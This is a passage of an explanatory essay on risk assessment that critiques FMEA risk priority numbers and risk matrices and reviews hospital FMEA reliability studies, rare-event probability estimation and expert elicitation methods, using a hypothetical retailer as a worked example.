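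A team can also change a colour or a score without changing the business. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* warns of "accident splitting", which means dividing one type of accident into several that each appear less risky. If the retailer lists outages from software faults and from network faults separately, each happens twice a year. The occurrence score falls from 7 to 6 and the RPN of each row falls from 56 to 48, below the fire's 50. The Ministry recommends using matrices to compare issues within one system, not to judge the absolute size of a risk.

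### How well people read a matrix

Most of this criticism is mathematical, but *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments that tested whether people could use the grids. The 2,699 participants were members of the British public. The grids showed one or two imaginary flood risks, with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. Each level stood for a fivefold increase over the one below, as in the British government's National Risk Register.

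In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw one of three grids or a short text with the same information. They answered 18 questions that required them to compare risks, such as which of two risks a council had reduced the most. The average scores were low throughout:

| Format | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 7.60 |
| Matrix with square cells | 7.20 |
| Matrix whose cells grow towards the top right | 7.75 |
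| Text only | 7.21 |

Only the grid with growing cells did significantly better than the text, by about half a question, while a standard matrix had no clear advantage.

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels on the levels. Half saw 1 to 5 and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, though everyone learned that each level was five times the one before. Scores averaged 7.61 with the first set of labels and 10.39 with the second. The difference remained clear after the researchers removed questions that people could answer by reading numbers off the axis. The labels affected scores far more than the grid did, and text with the second set did about as well as a grid with it, provided that a separate key explained the levels.

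This result is direct evidence that scores from 1 to 5 hide the size of the differences they stand for, even from people who have just read what the scores mean. The participants were mostly new to risk matrices and never had to sort a crowded grid of thirty risks, where a picture might help more. About 42% preferred the plain labels and 35% the new ones, so a company that switches will probably get some complaints at first.

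Colouring the grid adds another bias. Sutherland and Protopopescu's *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?* reports further studies in which people favoured changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people did this the most. A manager might pay to move one risk just across the border from red to yellow instead of making a larger cut in a risk that stays red. The leaflet advises leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

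### Replacements for the RPN

Researchers and industries have proposed many replacements. The scores for the retailer's three risks come out like this:

| Method | Payment outage | Warehouse fire | Wrong item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | €20,000 | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| RPN, S × O × D | 56 | 50 | 90 |
| S × O | 28 | 10 | 18 |
| S + O | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| S + O + D | 13 | 16 | 16 |
| Severity first, then O, then D | second | first | third |
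| 3^S + 3^O + 3^D | 2,277 | 59,295 | 19,935 |
| Car industry's action priority | medium | low | medium |

Wheeler instead writes the three scores side by side as a code and sorts by it. Severity comes first, occurrence breaks ties in severity, and detection breaks any that remain. With scores from 1 to 5, each of the 125 combinations gets its own code. The method needs no arithmetic, and the cosmetic flaw can no longer equal the safety hazard. But one point of severity now outweighs any difference in frequency. On the retailer's scale, a €12,000 loss once every 200 years would rank above a €9,000 loss every week, although the rare loss costs €60 a year on average and the weekly one €468,000. One of Wheeler's readers raised the same problem with the codes 799 and 811, since 811 ranks higher.

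One approach is to sort failures into three severity classes and then rank them by risk priority number (RPN) within each class. This keeps a trivial failure from ranking above a dangerous one and still provides an RPN for customers who require it. However, all the problems with multiplying scores remain within each class.

The car industry changed its official method in April 2019, when the American and German trade associations published a joint handbook. *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* (Durivage) describes how the handbook replaced the RPN with a table that gives each combination of scores a high, medium or low "action priority". For a high priority, the team must improve its controls or write down why the present ones are enough, an option described in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022). For a medium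 priority the team should do one of these, and for a low priority it may.

The table gives most weight to severity and least to detection. Barsalou compares two failures with an RPN of 120. The one with a severity of 10, an occurrence of 6 and a detection of 2 gets a high priority, while the one with a severity of 2, an occurrence of 6 and a detection of 10 gets a low one. The table also reverses many RPN rankings. For example, a combination with an RPN of 54 (9 × 6 × 1) gets a high priority, and one with an RPN of 210 (3 × 7 × 10) gets a low one.

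However, every failure with an occurrence score of 1 gets a low priority, whatever its severity, so the retailer's fire drops into the bottom class. That rule makes sense in the car industry, where a 1 can mean that the cause of the failure practically can't occur. On the retailer's scale, a 1 means less than once in 100 years, which can include a 1 in 200 chance each year of losing €6 million. A company that uses the table therefore has to use the scales designed for it. The table also has only three classes, so many rows in a long worksheet will tie, and it doesn't help a manager choose between two medium rows.

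A Quality Digest article welcomed the new handbook's use of qualitative ratings for occurrence, which older manuals had tied to failure probabilities. Teams no longer have to invent probabilities, but they also can't convert a score back into a frequency, and from there into money.

A more mathematical replacement is the exponential formula in the table above, 3^S + 3^O + 3^D, which takes 220 different values instead of 120 and so has fewer ties. But the largest score dominates the total, so a failure that scores 10 for detection alone would outrank one that scores 9 for both severity and occurrence. The fire ranks first entirely because of its severity.

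Fuzzy methods soften the sharp borders between levels. If €10,000 separates a severity of 4 from a 5, a cost of €9,900 might count as half a 4 and half a 5, so a small change in the estimate no longer causes a jump. The team then needs rules such as "if severity is high and occurrence is low, the priority is medium". With five levels for each of three factors, a complete set has 125 rules. Ciani and colleagues note that a complete set may contain hundreds of rules and that the rules are themselves subjective, which defeats much of the purpose. Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, avoid numbers altogether by ranking failures directly from the designers' verbal grades.

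Weights need a justification, but they often have none. A US Army matrix that Wall criticises gives likelihood a weight of 0.4 and consequence a weight of 0.6, without explanation. Wall describes the weighted scores as multiplied, but the numbers in the grid are weighted sums, such as 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.4 for the worst cell. Multiplying would have scaled every cell by 0.24 and left the ranking unchanged. Summed this way on logarithmic scales with steps of ten, the weights mean that a loss ten times larger counts as about 32 times worse. That could suit a firm worried about bankruptcy, but it should be a deliberate choice.

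Ciani and colleagues compared five formulas on ten failures in a train's air-conditioning system. They found the order given by the ordinary RPN the most reasonable, but this was their own judgement, because they had no record of breakdowns or costs to check it against. All five formulas ranked the same failure as the most critical, an electrical fault in a blower, which suggests that the choice of formula matters less when one failure stands out.

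Replacing the scores with money solves the arithmetic problem. A reader of Wheeler's column suggests multiplying the cost of a failure by the probability that it occurs and the probability that nobody detects it in time. For wrong items, if 4,000 picking mistakes a year each have a 0.5 probability of getting past the packing check and cost €15 when they do, the expected loss is €30,000 a year. An analyst can compare expected losses between rows, add them up or weigh them against the price of a safeguard.

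The same reader admits that exact figures are much harder to find in practice than in theory, and suggests giving an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate alongside the likely one. For threats to life, the reader would enter a very high penalty cost, but the ranking then depends on the size of that penalty. Expected loss still gives the fire the same rank as items that should rank differently.

### Fixed cut-offs

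Some customers require their suppliers to act on every failure above a certain RPN, often 100. Barsalou, citing other authors, advises against such limits. A limit of 100 is a tenth of the maximum RPN, but 513 of the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings reach it. Suppliers would have to act on 21 of the 100 combinations with a severity of only 2, but not on 23 of the 100 with the highest severity.

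None of the retailer's three risks reaches 100, so under that rule the team would do nothing about €80,000 of expected losses a year, including a fire that could end the business. It would also turn down the scanning system, which saves more than it costs. Whether a risk deserves action depends on what the action costs and how much it helps, and an RPN includes neither.

A cut-off also gives a team a reason to lower a score. A failure with 6 × 6 × 3 = 108 requires action, but lowering occurrence by one point brings it to 90, below the cut-off. Krisper gives a similar case from car electronics, where lowering a borderline score by one point can move a product from the strictest level to the next one down and halve the development work. The engineers who set the score often work for the company that pays for that development.

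A second table can rate a failure differently from its RPN, so the team has to check both. Durivage gives limits for scores from 1 to 5, in which an RPN of 30 to 49 is "undesirable" and anything above 49 is "intolerable". A failure with a severity of 4 and scores of 3 for occurrence and detection has an RPN of 36, so it is only undesirable. The second table, based only on severity and occurrence, rates the same failure as unacceptable.

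Barsalou used 10,000 random combinations of scores to test whether the action priority table would require fewer actions than a limit of 100. The two methods required about the same number if the team acted on both high and medium priorities, and the table required fewer if it acted only on high ones. Real scores aren't random, because teams tend to avoid the ends of the scale, so a company can't use the result to forecast its own workload. SAE's 2021 standard for the car industry allows either method.

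### Does the discussion matter more than the score?

Practitioners often reply that these criticisms miss the purpose of the exercise. One of Wheeler's readers argues that an FMEA is meant to make people think carefully about their risks and what to do about them. The reader thinks the debate over scoring distracts from badly described failures and causes, and that a team that does this work well will notice nonsensical scores. Julian Talbot (2018), who defends risk matrices, accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings with them, which implies that good users can manage the faults.

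The first part of the reply holds up well. The retailer's team found the double charges by going through a list of possible failures, before anyone had given a score. Even Wheeler, who never uses the method, agrees that going through such a list before production can show whether a team has overlooked something.

Teams may not notice when a score is misleading. A team would probably notice if a cosmetic flaw had the same RPN as a safety hazard, because their severity scores would be so different. But it would have no reason to question a score of 56 for outages and 50 for the fire. Skilled scoring doesn't fix the arithmetic either. The retailer's team placed each of its three risks in the correct row of every scale, and the RPNs still ranked them in the wrong order.

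Another reader gives a better argument for the scores, writing that safety teams tend to put all their resources into work at 1,000 feet because a fall from there is so terrible, while work at 10 feet causes 60 incidents a month. An occurrence score draws attention to the lower job, but the frequency itself, written as "60 a month", would do so more clearly than a 9 or a 10.

If the discussion is the main benefit, a team loses little by no longer multiplying its scores. Neither Wheeler nor the column's readers compared teams that score with teams that only discuss, and Cox found little research on whether matrices improve decisions at all. The retailer can more easily decide whether to keep its scores, because its team already had to estimate a cost and a frequency to look up each one. The team can write those two figures in the worksheet with no extra work, then multiply them to get an amount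 in euros to compare with the price of a sprinkler.

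## Do FMEA teams agree with each other and with the incident record?

Entering costs and frequencies in the worksheet fixes the arithmetic, but the result still depends on which failures the team lists and how well it judges them. Researchers can test this by having two teams analyze the same process, or by comparing a finished worksheet with reported incidents. Few have done either, and most of those studies were in hospitals.

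### Two teams, one process

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009), in *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, had two teams at one English hospital trust analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Both drugs can damage the kidneys or hearing, so staff have to check the level in the patient's blood. Each team had seven members, including a senior doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist, and met four times for 90 minutes. Nobody had done an FMEA before. The researchers gave both teams the same explanation, the same first and last steps and the same 10-point scales, and each team agreed its scores by discussion. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, a doctoral thesis, gives the full results:

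| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main steps in the process | 8 | 10 | Same basic stages |
| Failures | 50 | 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Range of RPNs | 12 to 168 | 32 to 576 | No shared failure with the same RPN |

The teams drew the process in much the same way but found mostly different failures in it, and they scored the shared failures very differently. Giving the drug at the wrong rate had an RPN of 100 in one worksheet and 576 in the other, and giving it to the wrong patient had RPNs of 12 and 168. The two top-five lists had no failure in common. If the hospital had acted on every RPN of 168 or more, it would have had three failures to fix under the first worksheet and 34 under the second.

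Some of the difference probably comes from who was on each team. The first team included a laboratory manager and made laboratory analysis a separate step. The second had four pharmacists and included two pharmacy reviews. Detection scores also widened the gap. The second team's RPNs added up to 3.2 times the first team's, but only 1.7 times when Shebl left detection out.

A second comparison found more agreement. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021) had two teams of pharmacists study how a hospital in Colombo, Sri Lanka, dispenses medicines to outpatients. One team listed 48 failures and the other 42, and 69 of these 90 entries matched an entry on the other team's list. By the same count, about 34 of the English teams' 100 entries matched. Anjalee and colleagues took the overlap as a sign of reliability,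 but the conditions made agreement easier. All 13 participants were pharmacists in one department who had attended a safety workshop five months earlier, and the process they studied covered only one stage of a patient's treatment.

Even these teams disagreed about the scores. Out of a maximum RPN of 100, one team gave 36 to copying the wrong dose onto a label and the other gave 6. Of the 24 shared failures in the final list, only four had the same RPN in both worksheets, and in 11 the higher RPN was at least twice the lower. The remedies differed too, with one team suggesting hiring more pharmacists for 28 of its failures and the other for four.

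Twelve of the 13 participants agreed that the results depend on the experience of the people involved. *Failure mode and effects analysis*, an interview study of 21 UK hospital staff, reports a similar view of the method as structured but subjective.

A team that agrees on scores by discussion, without first scoring separately, can also miss disagreement among its members. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, studied lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre, where a team of seven scored 34 failures separately before meeting. For half of the failures, members' scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale.

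### How many failures do both teams miss?

The overlap between two lists gives a rough idea of how many failures are on neither. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond in a similar way. They tag one catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch has tags. If a third does, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish.

Of the 50 failures on the second English team's list, 17 were also on the first team's, so the first team had found about 34% of what there was to find. The estimated total is

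50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147

Together the teams listed 83 different failures, which leaves about 64 that neither found. In Colombo, one team's final list has 34 failures and the other's has 32, with 24 in common. The same calculation gives an estimated total of 34 × 32 / 24 ≈ 45 failures, of which the teams had listed 42.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. Colleagues share habits and blind spots, and obvious failures tend to appear on both lists, so the real number of missed failures is probably higher. This matters most for Colombo, where all the participants did the same job in the same department.

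### Comparing worksheets with incident reports

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the two English worksheets with three years of reports in the trust's incident database. They found 52 reports involving the two drugs and kept 22, after leaving out cases such as children and dialysis patients, whom the FMEA did not cover. The worksheets included the type of failure in 13 of the 22. Seven of the other nine were doses that staff had failed to give, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. Neither team had listed a missed dose, although it was the failure that staff reported most often. (The thesis counts 23 incidents and 14 matches, which also leaves nine.)

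The worksheets therefore covered 59% of the incidents, close to the 56% that the fish calculation gives (83 of 147). The closeness is partly luck, because a sample of 22 is compatible with a true share from about 40% to 77%. The result also depends on how strictly one matches incidents to failures. Both teams had listed doses given at the wrong time, and counting missed doses as very late ones would raise the match to 20 of 22. But late and missed doses may need different safeguards, so the strict count seems fairer.

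A checklist might have caught the gap, because the US Department of Defense's six standard conditions include "fails to operate when it should", which for a drug round means a missed dose.

At the British cancer centre, staff reported 38 incidents in two years, during which the centre treated 750 patients. The 36 possible failures the team had listed covered 25 of these incidents. The other 13 were six delays, three problems with appointments, two skipped weekly scans, one failure to tell a patient about a change in treatment, and one software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable. None of the 38 incidents was worse than minor. The team may not have thought of a late appointment as a failure. Gilmore and Rowbottom added four failures to the worksheet afterwards.

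Shebl and colleagues also asked for reviews of the worksheets from 56 people they had originally invited to join the teams. Only three replied, all senior doctors. One was content, one questioned the evidence for the scales, and one pointed out failures missing from the worksheets, such as not checking for allergies. Three replies are too few to show how complete the worksheets were, but leaving out the failure to check for allergies is a serious gap.

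### Comparing scores with what happened

The 2012 paper also tested whether the teams' scores matched the ratings staff gave when they reported incidents. It reports the correlations, 0.42 for severity and 0.77 for probability, as non-significant. This is puzzling, because a correlation of 0.77 would mean the teams' probability scores closely tracked the staff's ratings.

In the thesis, 0.417 and 0.766 are the p-values, the chance of seeing a correlation at least this strong if the two sets of ratings were unrelated. The correlations were −0.174 and −0.092, so the paper printed the wrong figures. The correct ones are close to zero, but the test was weak. With the 13 pairs of probability ratings, only a correlation stronger than about 0.55 would have been significant. Staff had also rated every incident as "no harm" or "minor harm", which left little variation for the teams' severity scores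 to match. Most of the teams' scores were between 5 and 7, probably because the teams rated what a failure could do to a patient, while staff rated the harm they had seen.

An incident database can show that a type of failure happens, but it is a poor guide to how often, because hospital staff report only a small fraction of errors. Both teams estimated that doctors prescribed the wrong dose about once a week, or 156 times in three years, while the database held two such reports. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which voluntary reports picked up only 1% of prescribing errors. At that rate, two reports would imply about 200 errors, and the teams' estimate would be quite good. Under-reporting doesn't excuse the teams for overlooking missed doses, however.

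Shebl obtained better figures by counting failures directly. Over 26 days in 2008, the thesis followed 221 blood tests for the two drugs from the ward to the laboratory and back, and compared five kinds of failure with the teams' occurrence scores:

| Failure | Teams' estimates | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody phones the ward about a dangerously high level | 50% or more | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Handwritten request lacks the dose or timing | 12.5%; 50% or more | 10 of 45 (22%) |
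| Result missing from the patient's chart | 5%; 12.5% | 9 of 68 (13%) |
| Staff don't act on a result when they should | 0.007%; 12.5% | 3 of 45 (7%) |
| No monitoring instructions on the chart | 0.007% | 10 of 68 (15%) |

Six of the eight estimates are within a factor of three of the count. The other two are too low by factors of about 1,000 and 2,200. Both came from the first team, which gave an occurrence score of 3, meaning one case in 15,000. Shebl's rank correlation for the table was 0.50 (p = 0.113), which is some evidence of agreement but not proof. The counts are small, and the laboratory had changed its procedures since the teams met.

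Still, the pattern is useful to the retailer. People who see a failure every week seem to judge its frequency fairly well, so the scores to check first are the low ones, where somebody has decided that a failure practically never happens.

A company could collect such counts during its normal work. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, set up reporting terminals at a German hospital that offered staff a list of 23 failures from an earlier FMEA, so each report counted towards one row of the worksheet. The retailer's returns desk could do the same by listing the worksheet's failures as the reasons for a return.

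### Why hospitals, and what carries over

Hospitals are convenient places to test an FMEA because staff repeat the same tasks thousands of times and many hospitals already keep an incident database. They also have outside reasons to use the method. According to Anjalee and colleagues, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, asks for a yearly forward-looking risk assessment such as an FMEA, and UK law requires risk assessments for radiotherapy. Hospital researchers publish their results, while manufacturers have good reasons to keep their weak points private.

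Teams in other organisations will probably disagree too, because the causes of the disagreement aren't medical. Any team lists the failures its members have seen, and people interpret vague scales differently. In the English study, a probability score of 8 meant either one in eight events or once a week, and the scale didn't define an event, which could have been a patient, a prescription or a single dose.

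The English teams were new to the method and worked mostly from memory, so their results apply best to a company like the retailer, whose staff are filling in their first worksheet. A car parts supplier with standard scales, a trained facilitator and years of defect counts would probably get more consistent occurrence scores, though none of these studies included such a supplier.

### The cost in time

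Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, quotes an estimate by Franklin, Shebl and Barber, based on published hospital studies, that the average FMEA took eight people eight meetings of an hour and a half, or 96 staff hours. Gilmore and Rowbottom's radiotherapy FMEA took 29.5 hours, nearly half of them the facilitator's. The facilitator wrote the first list of failures alone, and the team removed two and added four at the meeting. Gilmore and Rowbottom found other radiotherapy studies that took up to 258 hours, the longest for a worksheet with 409 failures.

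Staff may lack time for even a short FMEA. Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues introduced the method in a Finnish children's hospital department (*Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, 2026). Staff proposed 19 topics in six months and completed analyses of eight. They dropped seven for lack of time. In three other cases the person in charge saw no need for an FMEA, and one unit couldn't find a suitable process.

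The eight that did were small, each taking three to six people between two and four hours. Together they used about 100 staff hours, roughly what Franklin, Shebl and Barber estimate for one average FMEA. The teams identified 59 failures and proposed 52 actions. The study didn't measure how many serious failures the quick worksheets missed, so we can't tell whether eight of them are more useful than one thorough one.

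The cost to a business is often modest. At €40 an hour, 96 hours cost about €3,800. The retailer's scanning system saves €5,000 a year after its own cost, so an FMEA that led to it would pay for itself within a year.

### Do failures become less common afterwards?

An FMEA is worthwhile if it reduces failures, but that effect is the least tested part of the method. Färlin-Helin and colleagues point out that FMEA studies usually recommend actions but seldom report a reduction in failures. Their own study doesn't report whether anyone carried out its 52 recommended actions.

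Some hospitals have repeated the FMEA after making changes, to see whether the RPNs fell. This comparison measures what the team thinks of its own improvements. The RPN can also stay the same when mistakes halve, as in the example of the retailer's scanners. Shebl and colleagues warn that a team judged this way may shift its attention from the patients to the numbers.

Counting real failures before and after an FMEA is better, but without a comparison group the count can still mislead, because companies often start an FMEA after a bad year. If the retailer averages four outages a year, it will have seven or more in about one year in nine. After a year with seven outages, there is an 89% chance that the next year will have fewer, even if nobody changes anything.

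Other changes can also distort before-and-after comparisons. Between the English teams' meetings in 2007 and Shebl's count in 2008, the trust introduced electronic request forms and machines that analysed blood samples all day instead of in two batches. These changes removed or reduced several failures on the teams' lists, and anyone simply comparing counts from before and after could have credited the FMEA with the whole improvement. Reports can also increase after an FMEA because staff have become more alert, which would make a successful project look like a failure.

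The effect of an FMEA is also hard to separate from that of whatever else a department does alongside it. *Incident Learning and Failure-Mode-and-Effects-Analysis Guided Safety Initiatives in Radiation Medicine* (Kapur, Goode and colleagues, 2013) describes an American radiotherapy department that used both its incident reports and an FMEA to choose six safety measures, so any later improvement could have come from either source.

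A business with several sites could run a cleaner test than any of these. If a chain had two similar warehouses that each shipped 2,000 wrong items a year, it could hold an FMEA at one and wait a year before holding one at the other. By chance alone, the two yearly counts would differ by more than about 125 in only one year out of 20, so a 10% fall, or 200 fewer mistakes, would stand out. Fires are too rare for this test. A third warehouse, where staff spent the same hours discussing their mistakes without a worksheet, would show whether an FMEA reduces mistakes more than discussion alone.

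## How good are probability estimates when there is little data?

The retailer can check its occurrence score for wrong items by counting them, but it has too little data to do the same for a warehouse fire. The building has gone ten years without a fire, so dividing fires by years gives a yearly chance of zero. A fire is still possible, so that estimate would be a poor reason to cancel the insurance.

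### Ten years without a fire

A clean record does rule out very high risks. If the chance of a fire is p each year, the chance of ten years without one is (1 − p)^10, which drops to 5% when p is about 26%. Statisticians therefore give 26% as the 95% upper bound. For long records, they use the rule of three, a shortcut that puts the bound at 3/n after n trials without an event. Here it gives 30%, which is slightly too high because ten years is a short record.

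An upper bound makes a poor estimate, though. At 26% a year, the warehouse would burn down about every four years. To get a best estimate, the analyst needs a prior, which is a view of the probability held before looking at the record. A common choice is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which works as if the analyst had already seen a fires in a + b years. After n more years with r fires, the estimate is

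(a + r) / (a + b + n)

| Prior | Worth | Estimate before the record | After ten years without a fire | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every value of p is equally likely | 1 fire in 2 years | 50% | 1/12 = 8.3% | €500,000 |
| Jeffreys: another standard "neutral" choice | half a fire in 1 year | 50% | 0.5/11 = 4.5% | €273,000 |
| Similar warehouses | 1 fire in 100 years | 1% | 1/110 = 0.9% | €55,000 |
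| The managers' own figure | 1 fire in 200 years | 0.5% | 1/210 = 0.5% | €29,000 |

Every row uses the same record, but the highest estimate is 17 times the lowest. Ten years without a fire move the third estimate only from 1% to 0.9%, so it comes almost entirely from the prior. The two "neutral" priors are the least believable, because they assume that a fire in any given year is as likely as not.

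Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, showed that after ten trials without an event, different neutral priors put the 95% upper bound anywhere from almost zero to 23.8%. They recommend a prior that reflects what the analyst knows. In their example, doctors have given a new contrast dye to 167 patients without a serious reaction, and the old dye causes serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new dye, while a prior centred on the old dye's 0.15% gives an estimate of 0.022%.

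That fall looks too large. A dye as risky as the old one would cause no reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time, so the clean record is weak evidence that the new dye is seven times safer. The fall comes from the shape of the prior, which puts most of its weight on risks very close to zero, so informed priors need this kind of check too.

Choosing a high figure to be safe can also make a risk look smaller. Winkler and colleagues describe a screening test for newborns that had given about 13,000 correct negatives before its first positive, which was for the daughter of one of them. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate gave the baby a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using a best estimate gave 5.3%. Similarly, a retailer that enters a deliberately high false-alarm rate for its smoke detectors will underestimate the chance that an alarm means fire.

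The first fire would raise the estimates sharply. Cook notes in *First time seeing a rare event* that the simple estimate then jumps from zero to 1/N. If the warehouse burned in its eleventh year, the Jeffreys estimate would rise from 4.5% to 12.5%, and the one based on similar warehouses from 0.9% to 1.8%.

### Borrowing other firms' records

The third row of the table relies on a reference class, a group of similar cases with recorded outcomes. For a fire, that could be an insurer's claims or a trade association's loss data. Atwood and Vaurio (2014), in *Zero failure data*, conclude that data from similar equipment often give more accurate estimates than neutral priors. Quigley, Bedford and Walls (2007), in *Estimating rate of occurrence of rare events with empirical bayes*, applied the same idea to railways, where the usual estimate for an event that has never happened is zero, which is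 too optimistic.

Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the group's own data. Suppose an insurer has ten years of records on 500 warehouses, with 50 fires, or 1% a year per warehouse. The insurer checks whether some warehouses have more fires than chance would explain. If the warehouses are nearly alike, the prior might count as 10 fires in 1,000 warehouse-years, and the retailer's estimate after ten years without a fire is 10/1,010, or 0.99%. If they differ a lot, the prior might count as only 0.2 fires in 20 warehouse-years, and the estimate is 0.2/30, or 0.67%. The retailer's own record counts for more in the second case, but the two estimates are still close.

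Choosing the group matters far more. Howard's two figures for a serious cyber incident differed sixteenfold because they covered different events at different organisations. The retailer also has to check which events and organisations its figures cover. Its 1 in 200 covers only fires that the sprinklers fail to contain, while an insurer may count every fire that led to a claim. If two plausible groups give 1 in 100 and 1 in 300, the retailer should use both figures in the rest of its analysis.

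Sometimes there is no group to borrow from. Lemiesa, Pal and Siegel (2025), in *AI on Small and Noisy Data Is Ineffective*, note that many industrial firms have no history of cyber incidents, and that analysts commonly fill the gap in a Bayesian network with flat priors. For a yes/no node, a flat prior is 50%, as in the first row of the table.

### How far to trust people's estimates

Without records, people have to guess, and they tend to be too sure of their guesses. The largest test of this on business managers is *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013), which used a quarterly survey of American finance executives, mostly chief financial officers. The executives forecast the next year's stock market return and gave a low and a high figure, each of which they thought the return had only a one-in-ten chance of passing. If they had judged the odds well, the return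 would have fallen between the two figures in 80% of forecasts. It did so in 36.3% of the 13,346 forecasts made from 2001 to 2011.

All the executives surveyed in one quarter faced the same market, so the 13,346 forecasts test only 40 yearly returns, and those years included a crash. But even in the calmest quarters, the ranges contained the actual return only 59% of the time. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past yearly returns spanned 42.2 points. Only 5% to 8% of the executives invited usually replied, so their answers may not represent the whole group.

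In the survey, executives who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also gave narrow ranges for their own firms' projects. This is some evidence that managers are overconfident about their own businesses too, although they may know them better and stock markets are unusually hard to predict.

Experience helped only a little. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with 14,800 forecasts, found that the executives' central forecasts were unbiased but their ranges were far too narrow. Benefits Canada reported that executives widened their ranges by about 7.5 points after a miss, when they needed another 23.1. Even those with the longest track records never widened their ranges enough.

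If forecast errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains the true value 36% of the time has to be about 2.7 times wider to contain it 80% of the time. The retailer's team was 90% sure that each of its five guesses about data theft was within a factor of 3 of the true value. If the team is as overconfident as the finance executives, the factor for each guess should be nearer 20, and the factor for the whole chain should be several hundred instead of 12. The team probably does better on familiar quantities, such as how many fraudulent emails arrive, but it can't know that without checking.

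An engineer who gives a narrow range also claims more knowledge than it seems. De Persis and colleagues convert an engineer's range of 1% to 5% into the prior Beta(2.5, 120), which is worth about 122 observations. If the range is for an event's yearly probability, the engineer is claiming the equivalent of about 122 years of observation. Ten years without the event would lower the estimate only from 2.0% to 1.9%.

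People can agree on a word for a probability while having very different numbers in mind. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of their senior members, asked what odds each had in mind, the answers ran from 20% to 80%. Official scales can be as loose. On the US Department of Defense's scale, a "probable" loss can have any chance from 10% to 100%. Kendrick assigns 50% or more to "highly likely" and about 20% to "moderately likely", and adds that most people see little difference between one chance in a hundred and one in a million. For the retailer's €6 million fire, those two chances mean expected losses of €60,000 and €6 a year.

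The first number given in a meeting can pull the others towards it, which is called anchoring. Kendrick warns that one optimistic project leader can anchor a whole team, though he bases this on experience, not an experiment. In *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006) list anchoring as one of four standard biases, along with incoherent calculation, having an interest in a particular answer, and giving too much weight to memorable events. They conclude from the psychological research that simply asking someone for a probability won't produce an accurate one.

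### Asking for a probability properly

An expert can't give a good probability for a vague event. Drużdżel, in *Probability Elicitation for Bayesian Networks*, recommends a clarity test, which replaces "gas price in 2026" with the average price of regular unleaded across all Pittsburgh gas stations on 1 January 2026. The retailer's "warehouse fire" could become "a fire next calendar year that stops dispatch for more than a week". With the original wording, one manager might picture a smouldering bin and another a total loss, so the rewording could prevent a tenfold disagreement between their estimates.

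Drużdżel also describes ways to get a probability without asking for it directly. In a reference lottery, the expert chooses between a prize if the event happens and the same prize if a wheel lands on its coloured part. The interviewer changes the size of the coloured part until the expert has no preference between the two. The coloured share of the wheel is then the expert's probability for the event. This works well for a late delivery, but for a 1-in-200 fire the coloured part would be less than two degrees wide, and few people can judge that.

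#### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke's method, which its users call the classical model, tests the experts. They answer the questions the firm cares about, mixed with test questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, typically the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The method then works as follows:

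1. The analyst counts how often the true answers to the test questions fall in each part of the expert's ranges. About nine in ten should fall between the low and high figures, split evenly around the middle one.
2. The expert gets a calibration score, roughly the probability that a well-calibrated person would do this badly by luck.
3. The expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
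4. The product of the two scores sets the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration is too poor get none.
5. The analyst combines the experts' answers to the real questions using these weights.

Calibration matters more than how narrow the ranges are. If a manager gives 90% ranges for ten questions and nine contain the true answer, the result is unremarkable, because a well-calibrated person would get nine or fewer about two thirds of the time. A well-calibrated person would get four or fewer only about once in 7,000 tries, and narrow ranges can't make up for a score that low. Ten questions are too few to detect mild overconfidence, though, since a well-calibrated person gets seven or fewer about 7% of the time.

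In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional applications of the method from 2006 to March 2015. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. A weighted combination of their estimates was more accurate and more informative than equal weighting, and it scored better in 32 of the 33 studies.

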